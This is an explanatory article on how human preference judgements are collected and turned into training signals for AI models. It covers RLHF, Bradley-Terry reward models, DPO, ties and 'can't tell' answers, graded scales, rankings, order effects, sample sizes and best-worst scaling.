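# Asking people to judge AI outputs: comparative rating methods, "don't know" answers and rater uncertainty

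## How a human judgement becomes a training signal

Companies that build AI models ask people to read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Many thousands of these picks are then used either to rank models against each other or to train a model to write more of what people pick. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the engineering theory of steering a system towards a goal.

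Training on human comparisons took its modern form about a decade ago. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of video clips, a second or two long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained software agents on the answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers now also train on judgements by other AI models and, where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, on the result of the check. Lambert notes that outsiders do not know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

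The word *rater* covers everyone who gives such judgements, including paid annotators, survey participants and ordinary chatbot users asked to pick their favourite of two answers shown side by side. The *elicitation format*, meaning the question and the answers on offer, limits what a rater can convey. Under *forced choice*, the rater must name a winner. Other formats allow an *opt-out*, an answer that names no winner, such as "tie", "can't tell", "both bad" or "skip".

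### Why raters compare instead of scoring

A developer could ask raters to mark each answer out of ten, but some raters mark more severely than others. Suppose that one rater marks two points lower than everyone else. If she marks answer A and a colleague marks answer B, the gap between the marks reflects differences between the raters as well as between the answers. If she compares A and B herself, her severity lowers both by the same amount and doesn't affect the comparison. Comparison also helps when a rater's standards drift over an afternoon, provided that she sees the two answers together.

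Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent absolute scores. Their second reason was that raw scores can vary greatly in size, which makes them awkward for a model to predict, whereas a comparison has only a winner and a loser.

Developers also ask people to write ideal answers, but writing a good answer is harder than recognising one. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer that a computer could then maximise. Developers therefore came to rely on asking raters to compare answers. A comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not how good either one was, so two brilliant answers and two dreadful ones can produce the same record.

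### One judgement, followed through

For example, a language model writes two answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a ten-year-old." Answer A explains that sunlight is a mix of colours and that air bounces the blue part around the most. Answer B gives the same explanation in terms of Rayleigh scattering and the inverse fourth power of the wavelength. A rater picks A without hesitation.

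The developer now stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the answer was preferred to the alternative on the screen, and as Lambert points out, every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

A single record is of little use by itself, and no company could afford to have people judge everything its model writes during training. The developer therefore uses the records to train a *reward model*, which stands in for the rater. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model. They removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into words, and trained the rest to read a prompt and an answer and output a single number, the reward. Their raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected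 ones across the whole collection. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

In the last step, the language model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats many times. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because if it moved too far, it would produce text on which the reward model's scores mean little. The rater's click on A thus has a small effect on how the language model explains rainbows, and perhaps unrelated topics such as tax law.

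### The Bradley-Terry model

Between the stored picks and the numerical reward stands a formula. Write rA and rB for the rewards of the two answers. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The *Bradley-Terry model* gives the probability that output A beats output B for the same prompt as 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))), where rA and rB are the outputs' scores. The difference rA − rB is called the *reward margin*. If the margin is 1, the probability is about 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins about 73 comparisons in 100. If the margin is 0, the probability is one half. Ernst Zermelo described the model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). Chess's Elo ratings use a closely related model.

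The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 5 to both scores changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to the other answer's score. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, their judgements also do not determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another.

To fit the reward model, the developer computes a *loss* for each record. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Training lowers the average loss.

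| Reward margin (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When the reward model scores the output the rater rejected above the one they preferred, that comparison produces a large loss and a strong push to change the model's parameters. If the model already scores the preferred output much higher, the comparison changes the parameters very little.

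The usual justification for this formula goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 described a judgement as a noisy measurement. In this model, each answer has a true value that nobody observes. The rater's impression of an answer equals its true value plus a random error, and she picks the answer that made the stronger impression. The errors seldom reverse the order of two answers whose true values are far apart, but they do so nearly half the time when the values are close.

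The exact curve depends on how the errors are distributed. Thurstone assumed a bell curve, which gives a slightly different model. Errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that describes the largest of many random quantities, give Bradley-Terry exactly. Hamilton and colleagues retell a psychological explanation from 1967, in which a sensation arises from many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the errors follow the bell curve, and if the strongest stimulus prevails, the result is Bradley-Terry. In practice the two fitted models usually come out very similar. The errors also set the unit for the reward. In the formula as written, the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a margin of 1 is smaller than the typical noise, and the better answer still loses more than a quarter of the time.

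As the margin grows, the predicted chance of a wrong pick approaches zero, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, that calculates rewards from the language model's own probabilities. To get an answer's reward, DPO divides the answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the model it started from, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant. With these rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, developers can use the same loss to train the language model directly on chosen and rejected answers.

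### A pair the rater cannot separate

The same rater then gets the same prompt with two other answers. Answer C reads "Air scatters the blue part of sunlight more than the rest." Answer D reads "Of all the colours in sunlight, air scatters blue the most." She reads both twice and finds neither better. The format is forced choice, so she clicks on C, which happens to be on the left.

The developer stores the prompt, C as chosen and D as rejected. This record has the same three fields and carries the same weight as the earlier one, in which she preferred A to B without doubt. If the reward model starts with a margin of 0 on both pairs, both have a loss of 0.69, and training initially pushes C above D as strongly as it pushes A above B. If the margin between C and D reaches 1, the reward model will predict that raters prefer C 73% of the time, when they are actually evenly split.

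Pairs like this are common because both answers often come from the same model, and a model often gives much the same answer twice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* acknowledges that its comparisons lack an unambiguous right answer, especially between similar outputs, and that similar outputs made up much of its training data. Lambert reproduces two replies, very close in content, that ChatGPT gave him to compare.

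Defenders of forced choice can reasonably reply that the Bradley-Terry model expects random picks in close cases. If a hundred people compare C with D and each picks at random, about fifty will choose each one, and the margin that best fits an even split is 0, which is correct. On this view, the random picks do no harm and even carry information, because a near-even split shows that the pair is close.

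The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that each comparison is judged more than once and that undecided raters choose at random. Neither is always true in practice. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons judged by only one contractor each, and a single judgement cannot show whether raters are split. The reward model can partly compensate by pooling similar pairs, but only if the pairs are similar in the respect that matters. Raters with no preference also have habits that can make their choices less random. If a hundred undecided raters all choose the longer answer, the records will show a unanimous preference for length, and more data from the same raters will not correct it. Lambert includes a preference for long answers among the biases that developers should look for in preference data.

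DPO does not avoid this problem. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that its original form assumes every pair has a clear winner. A pair's effect on the model depends on how badly the model's own scores order the two answers, and the rater's confidence is not part of the calculation. At the first step, the model in training is identical to the one it started from, so the margin between the two scores is 0 for every pair, and firm preferences and guesses get the same weight. Some formats ask the rater how much better the winner is, but developers usually reduce the reply to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

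### What a rater may mean by not choosing

The obvious remedy is to let the rater decline to judge. A "skip" without a reason can mean at least six different things, and what the developer learns from it depends on which one the rater meant.

The rater may mean that *the two outputs are equal*. This is a tie in the strict sense, and it is as definite a judgement as a preference. It corresponds to a margin of 0 in the formula, and long-established versions of the Bradley-Terry model include it as a third outcome.

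The rater may instead mean *I cannot tell*. One answer may well be better, but by less than she can detect. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper, whose work Chen and colleagues build on, described judges who could not perceive small differences. The prompt may also be too unclear for anyone to say which answer gives the user what they wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to skip requests that were very unclear. Unlike "equal", "I cannot tell" describes the rater's view of the answers rather than the answers themselves. Christiano and colleagues separated the two from the start, with one reply for clips that were equally good and another for clips the rater was unable to compare, and treated them differently in training.

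A third possibility is that the answers are good in different ways. Answer A is friendly and loose, answer B is dry and exact, and the rater sees this but can't weigh one quality against the other. If neither answer is better and they are not equally good either, the pair is a case of *incomparability*. This can look just like a tie, but a small improvement, such as removing a clumsy phrase from A, can distinguish the two. If the answers were exactly equal before, A must now be better, whereas if they were incomparable, the rater may still be unable to choose. A reward model can't represent incomparability because it gives each answer a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

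"*Both are bad*" tells us that the rater thinks both answers are of poor quality, but the rater may still think one is better than the other. This may be the most valuable reply for someone who wants to know whether the AI model is fit for use. The Bradley-Terry model can't use it, because it predicts preferences from the difference between two scores, and lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change that difference.

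The remaining two meanings concern the rater more than the answers. Someone who says *I lack the knowledge* cannot check whether the inverse fourth power in answer B is right. Reading for longer will not help her, but a physicist could settle the point in seconds. The sensible response is therefore to pass the pair to another rater, which would be pointless if the answers were equal.

Last, the rater may mean *I do not want to decide*. She may have a clear preference but decline to state it because the topic, such as abortion, makes her uncomfortable, because she is tired at the end of a long shift, or because skipping is quicker. In this case, the opt-out loses information that a forced choice would have captured.

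## Pairs, graded scales and rankings

When a rater opts out, the information lost depends on which answers the format allowed. Developers ask raters to score an output, pick a winner, pick a winner and grade that choice, or rank several outputs. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert reports that developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep scores as supporting information.

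### Scores for single outputs

The rater sees a prompt with one output and picks a number, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, which the developer stores. The thumbs up and thumbs down under a chatbot's reply are a two-point version of this format.

A developer can train a reward model to predict the scores directly, by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the rater's number, or turn the scores into pairs. For each prompt, the highest-scoring output becomes the chosen one, and a lower-scoring output picked at random becomes the rejected one.

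Scores have the advantage of letting a rater report that both outputs are very bad without a separate option for saying so. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings but collected scores from 1 to 7 to assess their models.

The main weakness of graded scales is that raters differ in how harshly they score and how much of the scale they use. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, found that average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 for the harshest rater to 3.65 for the most generous. Some raters gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while others did so up to 81% of the time. Subtracting each rater's average would remove the difference in severity, but raters who mostly give extreme scores still wouldn't be comparable with those who avoid them.

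Scores are also coarse, so two outputs that differ in quality can get the same score. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score the outputs of a small language model from 1 to 7. About 80% of the outputs scored above 4, and many got a 7.

### Pairs, with and without grades

In the binary format, the rater only picks the winner, so a firm preference and a guess are recorded the same way. To address this, raters using graded pairs also say how much better the winner is.

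At first, developers asked for grades but left them out of the training loss. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had raters compare summaries of Reddit posts. Raters wrote down what the summaries seemed to say before reading the post, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary the rater preferred, and used the grades for quality control. For each rater, they worked out the confidence level above which the rater's choices should agree with their own 80% of the time, and they tested reward models only on choices above that level. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint and, according to Lambert, also reduced each rating to which output the rater preferred.

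Stiennon and colleagues tried discarding low-confidence choices and found that, though less useful than confident ones, they were still better to include than to omit. This gives some support to forced choice. Their raters were about as consistent as the researchers: raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, and researchers on 73%. On the hardest pairs, the researchers' agreement fell to about 65%, but it rose to about 95% after they discussed the cases. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one judgement per pair because it wanted as many pairs as possible.

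Meta's researchers put the grade into the loss. In *Llama 2* (2023), their report on a family of chat models, they describe more than a million comparisons on a four-grade scale. They changed the Bradley-Terry loss to

loss = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)))

where m is an extra margin that grows with the grade. Suppose that the chosen output already scores 1 point above the rejected one. With m = 0 the loss is 0.31, as in the ordinary formula. With m = 1 it is 0.69, the same as if the two scores were level, so training keeps pushing them apart. With m = 3 it is 2.13. The researchers tried a small and a large set of margins and measured how often the reward model picked the rater's winner on new pairs:

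| Rater's grade | m (small / large) | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 / 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 / 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 / 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 / 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margin improved accuracy by at most half a percentage point. It also pushed the reward scores towards two extremes, which worried the researchers because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the spread of rewards. The rows differ much more than the columns. On the lowest grade, the reward model did little better than chance, with or without a margin. The share of pairs in that grade grew sharply over the project's 14 batches because the chat model was improving and raters increasingly had to choose between two good outputs.

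Another way to use the grade is to multiply the ordinary loss by it, so that a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better". This gives the comparison more weight but, unlike a margin, does not require a wider gap between the scores. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the multiplier in *HelpSteer3-Preference* because it had worked better than both the ordinary loss and the margin in their earlier experiments.

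Their dataset, which NVIDIA released openly, shows how heavily ratings can be processed before they become training data. More than 6,400 raters judged about 40,000 pairs on a six-point scale without a midpoint, from −3 (the first output is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Three to five raters graded each pair and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team kept the three grades that agreed best, dropped the pair if even those were more than 2 points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. If the three grades are +1, +1 and −1, the average of 0.33 rounds to 0, so a two-to-one majority becomes a tie that no rater chose. The team published these tied pairs but left them out of reward-model training. The dataset's agreement statistic is 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but the team attributes part of that to the removal of outliers and disputed pairs.

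Grades may also depend on who trained the raters. Wang and colleagues found that grades clustered around −2 and +2 on general, scientific and coding prompts, but near 0 on multilingual prompts, which a different contractor handled. The team suspects that one contractor encouraged firmer verdicts, so "slightly better" from one workforce may not equal "slightly better" from another. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the outputs differed less in quality.

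Raters also don't always give the same answer twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people used a five-point scale to compare chatbot replies written with and without access to their personal details. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first said "much better" (74%) and in 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better" (59%). The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs. It is plausible that stronger preferences are more stable, but with so few cases the 15-point gap is less than one and a half standard errors, and some of the changed answers may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

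### Rankings of several outputs

Ranking several outputs gives more comparisons per prompt than judging a single pair. If a rater puts four outputs in the order A, B, C, D, the ranking gives six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. In general, k outputs give k(k − 1)/2 pairs, because each output is paired with k − 1 others and k(k − 1) counts every pair twice. Ouyang and colleagues had raters score each output separately, then rank the whole set from best to worst. Their largest sets had nine outputs, which give 36 pairs.

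Pairs derived from a ranking are not independent, and they carry less information than the same number of separate judgements. Six separate comparisons of four outputs can come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but four outputs have only 24 possible orders. The other 40 outcomes all contain a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A ranking cannot contain circles, so it hides any inconsistency that separate comparisons would have exposed. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, while 36 separate comparisons of them can come out in about 69 billion ways.

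A single mistake in a ranking can also make several pairs wrong. If the rater misreads D and puts it last when it belongs first, three of the six pairs are wrong. If a different rater had compared each pair, three people would have had to make a mistake to produce the same errors. A margin of error computed as though a hundred rankings of nine outputs were 3,600 independent judgements will therefore be far too small.

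The dependence between pairs caused the reward model to overfit. When the OpenAI team shuffled all the pairs into one collection, each output appeared in as many as eight of them, and after a single pass through the data the model had learned peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. The team then trained on all the pairs from a prompt together and divided their total loss by the number of pairs. This gave each ranking the same weight whatever its length, and the model had to process each output only once per pass. Its predictions on new judgements also improved considerably.

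A ranking doesn't show how much better one output is than another. The order A, B, C, D is the same whether D is slightly worse than C or complete nonsense. Ranking nine long outputs is also hard, and the middle places are probably the least reliable. Best-worst scaling avoids this difficulty by asking raters to pick only the best and worst outputs.

### The same outputs in different formats

If every format measured the same underlying preference, a developer could choose the cheapest. Bansal and colleagues tested this by collecting scores and pairwise choices independently for the same outputs. The choices included "equal", and two outputs with the same score also counted as equal. For 500 pairs that people judged, the results were:

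| | Chose "equal" | Chose output 1 | Chose output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Output 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Output 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats produced the same result on only 40.6% of pairs. The paper's headline that scores and choices disagree about 60% of the time is correct, but it makes the conflict sound worse than it is, because in most mismatches one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The formats produced opposite winners on 14.2% of pairs. Agreement is still poor, since two unrelated sets of results with the same totals of wins and ties would match on about 33% of pairs, and when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed a third of the time.

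It is less clear that the format causes the mismatch, since people also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63.1%. The mismatch between formats is therefore about as large as the ordinary disagreement between people, and may be mostly due to it. The raters' explanations suggest that format has some effect, however. In one case, raters comparing two outputs liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those scoring each output separately marked the dense one down for its density and for straying from the task.

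The researchers then trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by the AI model GPT-3.5. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 outputs, and had people judge the picks against the outputs of a stronger model. When people judged by choosing, training on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points and training on scores raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 points for choices and 5.0 for scores. The researchers conclude that an evaluation favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback. The results from choosing fit that claim, but the 0.7-point difference under scoring is negligible with 553 prompts, so it shows only that the advantage of training on choices disappeared.

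In more recent work, raters are modestly more consistent when they compare pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the correlation between one rater's ranking of the items and the group's ranking ran from 0.78 to 0.92 when raters compared pairs, and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items singly. Raters can share a bias, so closer agreement doesn't necessarily make a ranking more accurate. Developers can also use both methods. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA's researchers added pairwise grades to outputs that already had scores, to compare the two kinds of reward model on matched data. They ended up combining the two, and their reward model ranked first among more than 140 on a leaderboard that October.

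### Order effects

A rater comparing two outputs may favour the one on the left or the one she reads first. Every pairwise rater in the aesthetics study chose item A more than half the time, with rates from 53% to 70%. The raters may have favoured the first position, or the items in that position may have been better. Randomising the sides separates the two explanations, and Meta's researchers did this when they compared Llama 2 with rival models.

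Randomising which output appears on the left turns position bias into noise, but it doesn't recover the lost preferences. Suppose raters prefer model B's output 60% of the time when they compare the two, but in 30% of cases they click on the left one without comparing. With random sides, those clicks split evenly between the models, so B still wins, but its win rate falls to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%. Randomising also doesn't correct a shared preference for long outputs.

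A developer can check whether raters share a lean towards the first or second output by averaging their grades. In the HelpSteer3 data, the average was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the largest lean, in the coding portion, was −0.13 towards the first output. These averages suggest little shared lean, although opposite leanings among individual raters would cancel out.

The direct test for order effects is to show the same pair in both orders, but a person who sees the pair again may remember her first answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a study mainly of AI judges, therefore gave the two orders to different people, and found high rates of inconsistency. But two people may disagree whatever the order, so this result doesn't measure the effect of order. The researchers estimated that repeating all their consistency checks with human experts would take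 100 days and cost about $82,000. A second query to an AI judge costs almost nothing. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 every pair in both orders and recorded "equal" whenever its choice flipped, and 47% of pairs came out as equal.

### How many judgements a small difference needs

Noise of all these kinds matters most when two models are nearly as good as each other. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applies a standard statistical formula to the problem. Let δ be the distance between a model's true win rate and 50%. If the two models are equally good, the win rate observed in n judgements typically strays from 50% by about 0.5/√n. Suppose that the developer accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference between equal models and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real one. Then δ must be about 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 times that typical error, which gives

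n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

| True win rate of the better model | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 51% | 26,300 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of judgements needed. In the example with the careless clicks on the left, the fall from 60% to 57% roughly doubles that number, from 263 to 537.

Lee looked at 34 pairs of models that had each received at least 200 judgements with a winner on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' replies to their own prompts. In half of these pairs, one model won so often that 26 judgements would have been enough to establish a difference. But in the six pairs where the win rate was within 10 points of even, about 500 were typically needed. Comparisons in general probably need more judgements than these figures suggest, because pairs with a clear difference tended to attract more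 judgements and so were more likely to be included. A developer comparing this month's model with last month's is likely to have a close pair. If 300 judgements then show no significant difference, that means the test was too small, not that the models are equal.

Lee proves that when the difference between two models is small and spread across all kinds of prompts, no scheme for choosing prompts does substantially better than sampling them in proportion to how common they are. A fixed set of well-defined tasks can help, because preferences then vary less from prompt to prompt. On one such benchmark, the variance was about a third lower than on Chatbot Arena. However, the result covers only the tasks in the set.

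The formula also assumes independent judgements. If a rater ranks four outputs from each of two models in a single list, the ranking yields 16 pairs that compare the models, but these do not count as 16 independent judgements. Lee discards ties, so n includes only judgements in which the rater picks a winner. If a quarter of the answers are ties, a developer who needs 731 decisive judgements has to collect about 975.

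## Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, a rater reads a small set of items, often four, and picks the best and the worst rather than ranking them all. "Best" can mean highest on any property of interest, so a rater might pick the angriest and least angry of four tweets.

The method comes from marketing research. The book chapter *Basic models* (Louviere, Flynn and Marley, 2015) credits Louviere and Woodworth's 1990 work and a 1992 article by Finn and Louviere on public concern about food safety. Marketers usually call the method MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. They typically show respondents three to six items at a time from a list of 20 to 100, according to *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025).

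### What two picks reveal

Suppose a rater reads four explanations of why the sky is blue, labeled A to D, and picks A as the best and D as the worst. Her two picks place A above B, C and D, and place B and C above D. This settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

In a set of k items, the best beats the other k − 1 and the worst loses to the other k − 1. Both counts include the pair of best and worst, so picking these two items determines the order of 2(k − 1) − 1 = 2k − 3 of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

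| Items in the set | Pairs in total | Pairs settled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| 8 | 28 | 13 | 46% |

Picking the best and worst of three items ranks all three. Larger sets take longer to read and leave more items in the middle unranked, so most researchers use four.

As with pairs taken from a ranking, these five pairs carry less information than five separate comparisons, because a rater can give only 4 × 3 = 12 different best-worst answers.

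### Building the sets and scoring the items

To score a large collection, researchers spread the items over many overlapping sets, commonly twice as many sets as items. With 1,000 items, they would use 2,000 sets of four, and each item would appear in eight sets. Comparing every pair of items would take 499,500 comparisons.

How often an item wins depends partly on the items it is compared with. A mediocre answer will look excellent if the other three in its set are always dreadful. Ideally, each item would face strong rivals in some sets and only weak ones in others, so that its share of wins tracked its quality. Nobody knows the items' quality in advance, however, so random variety has to suffice. In *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017) drew their sets at random under two rules: each item appears in eight sets, and no two items appear together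 more than once. Each item is therefore compared with 24 others.

In stricter designs, called balanced incomplete block designs, every pair of items appears together equally often. With 13 items, 13 well-chosen sets of four are enough for every pair to appear together exactly once. These designs quickly become impractical for larger collections, since 3,000 items would need about 750,000 sets.

The usual score is a simple count:

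score = (times best − times worst) / times shown

If an answer appears in eight sets and three raters judge each set, the answer is judged 24 times. If raters pick it as best 12 times and as worst 3 times, its score is (12 − 3)/24 = 0.375. Scores run from −1, for an answer that raters always pick as worst, to 1, for one they always pick as best. When the sets are well mixed, this simple count gives much the same results as more complex statistical models. A model is more useful when some answers were compared with stronger competitors than others were, because it can adjust for the difference.

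### Two models of the rater's picks

Marley and Louviere published the best-known model in 2005, and Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, restate it. In the *maxdiff model*, every item i has a value u_i. The probability that a rater picks b as best and w as worst is

P(b, w) = exp(u_b − u_w) / (sum of exp(u_i − u_j) over all ordered pairs of different items)

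The bigger the gap between two items, the more likely the rater is to name them as the best and worst. This formula follows if the rater picks a best item with probability proportional to exp(u), independently picks a worst item with probability proportional to exp(−u), and starts again if both picks are the same item.

Let A, B, C and D have the values 2, 1, 0 and −1. The gap between A and D is 3, and exp(3) is about 20.1. Adding the exponentials of the gaps for all 12 ordered pairs gives about 44.4. The chance that the rater names both the true best and the true worst is therefore 20.1/44.4, or about 0.45, compared with 1/12, or about 0.08, for a rater who guesses at random.

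In the *sequential model*, the rater picks the best item first and then the worst of those that remain. She picks A as best with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0) + exp(−1)) = 7.39/11.48, or about 0.64. The signs change for the second pick because items with lower values are now more likely to be chosen. She picks D as the worst of B, C and D with probability exp(1) / (exp(−1) + exp(0) + exp(1)) = 2.72/4.09, or about 0.67. The probability that she makes both picks is the product of the two, about 0.43.

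| Rater's answer | Maxdiff model | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|
| A best, D worst | 0.452 | 0.428 |
| A best, C worst | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| B best, D worst | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Any of the other nine | 0.216 | 0.247 |

The models differ little here, and Louviere and colleagues found that the order of the picks makes only a small difference to estimates for whole groups, though it can matter more for estimates about individuals. They advise using a model that fits the task, so the sequential model is the natural choice when people must pick the best item first and then the worst. The names can cause confusion. In *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, De Palma and Kilani (2023) say that most software packages implement the sequential formula under the name MaxDiff.

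The two models also use different units. With only two items, the sequential model becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a difference of 1 gives the better item a 73% chance of winning. The maxdiff formula doubles the difference, so the same difference gives 88%. A developer who wants to combine best-worst judgements with pairwise ones needs to account for these different units. Either formula can replace Bradley-Terry in training a reward model, with the rewards serving as the items' values.

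### Is it more reliable than a rating scale?

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, ran the first systematic comparison of the two methods. They asked American raters how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. For the rating scale, 20 people scored each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, 10 people judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms, picking the most positive and the most negative. Each method produced just over 64,000 annotations.

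Nobody knows the true positivity of a word, so the researchers measured whether each method gave repeatable results. They split the annotations at random into two halves, scored every term from each half separately, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They repeated this 100 times. The average is the *split-half reliability*:

| Terms | Number | Best-worst scaling | Rating scale |
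|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a degree adverb, such as "very" | 724 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Phrases with a modal verb, such as "might" | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negator, such as "never" | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The overall gap is small, but it is much wider for complex phrases. Positive phrases with a negator, such as "not hurt" and "nothing wrong", are hard to place on a nine-point scale. They also lie close together, which usually lowers correlations, yet best-worst scaling still ordered them fairly consistently. Part of the reason may be that people use rating scales inconsistently. When raters scored the same term again, minutes to days later, they changed their score 37% of the time.

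A best-worst annotation involves four terms and two answers, whereas a rating involves one term and one answer, so equal numbers of annotations do not mean equal work. With equal numbers, raters saw each term 80 times in the best-worst sets and 20 times on the scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad acknowledge the difference in mental effort but did not measure it. In their data, best-worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with about 30% of the annotations that the rating scale needed. It therefore saves time only if one best-worst annotation takes less than about 3.3 times as long as one rating. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate by Glenn and colleagues that best-worst judgements take about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories. That figure comes from a different task, but if it held here, the rating scale would take less time to reach the same reliability.

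High reliability also doesn't guarantee that the scores are right, since both halves can share a bias. With all the annotations, the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.93, but they were almost uncorrelated (−0.05) for positive phrases with a negator. The low reliability of the ratings probably explains much of this disagreement.

Reliability tends to be lower for longer texts. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez had raters judge whole tweets for the strength of the writer's emotion, and found reliabilities from 0.78 for anger to 0.88 for joy. *SemRel2024* (2024) reports values from 0.64 to 0.96 across its datasets for *semantic relatedness*, or how close two sentences are in meaning. The tweet study had only three annotations per set, so length is not the only explanation. A developer still shouldn't expect 0.98 from raters comparing four pages of legal advice.

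### A cheaper scale as a substitute

Han and colleagues asked whether a simpler format could reproduce the results of best-worst scaling. They first designed a thorough version of best-worst scaling as a standard, and used it to order Amazon product reviews by how positive they were. Raters pick the best and worst of four random reviews, which become the upper and lower reference reviews. Every later set contains both reference reviews and two new ones. Reviews that beat the upper reference go into a top group, those that lose to the lower reference go into a bottom group, and the rest go into a middle group. The procedure then repeats within each group, so three groups become nine and then 27.

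This takes a lot of work, because raters must consider every review again in each round. If a rater puts a review in the wrong group in the first round, later rounds can't move it out, because they only sort reviews within each group. The researchers also assigned just one rater to each set, so no second rater checked these choices.

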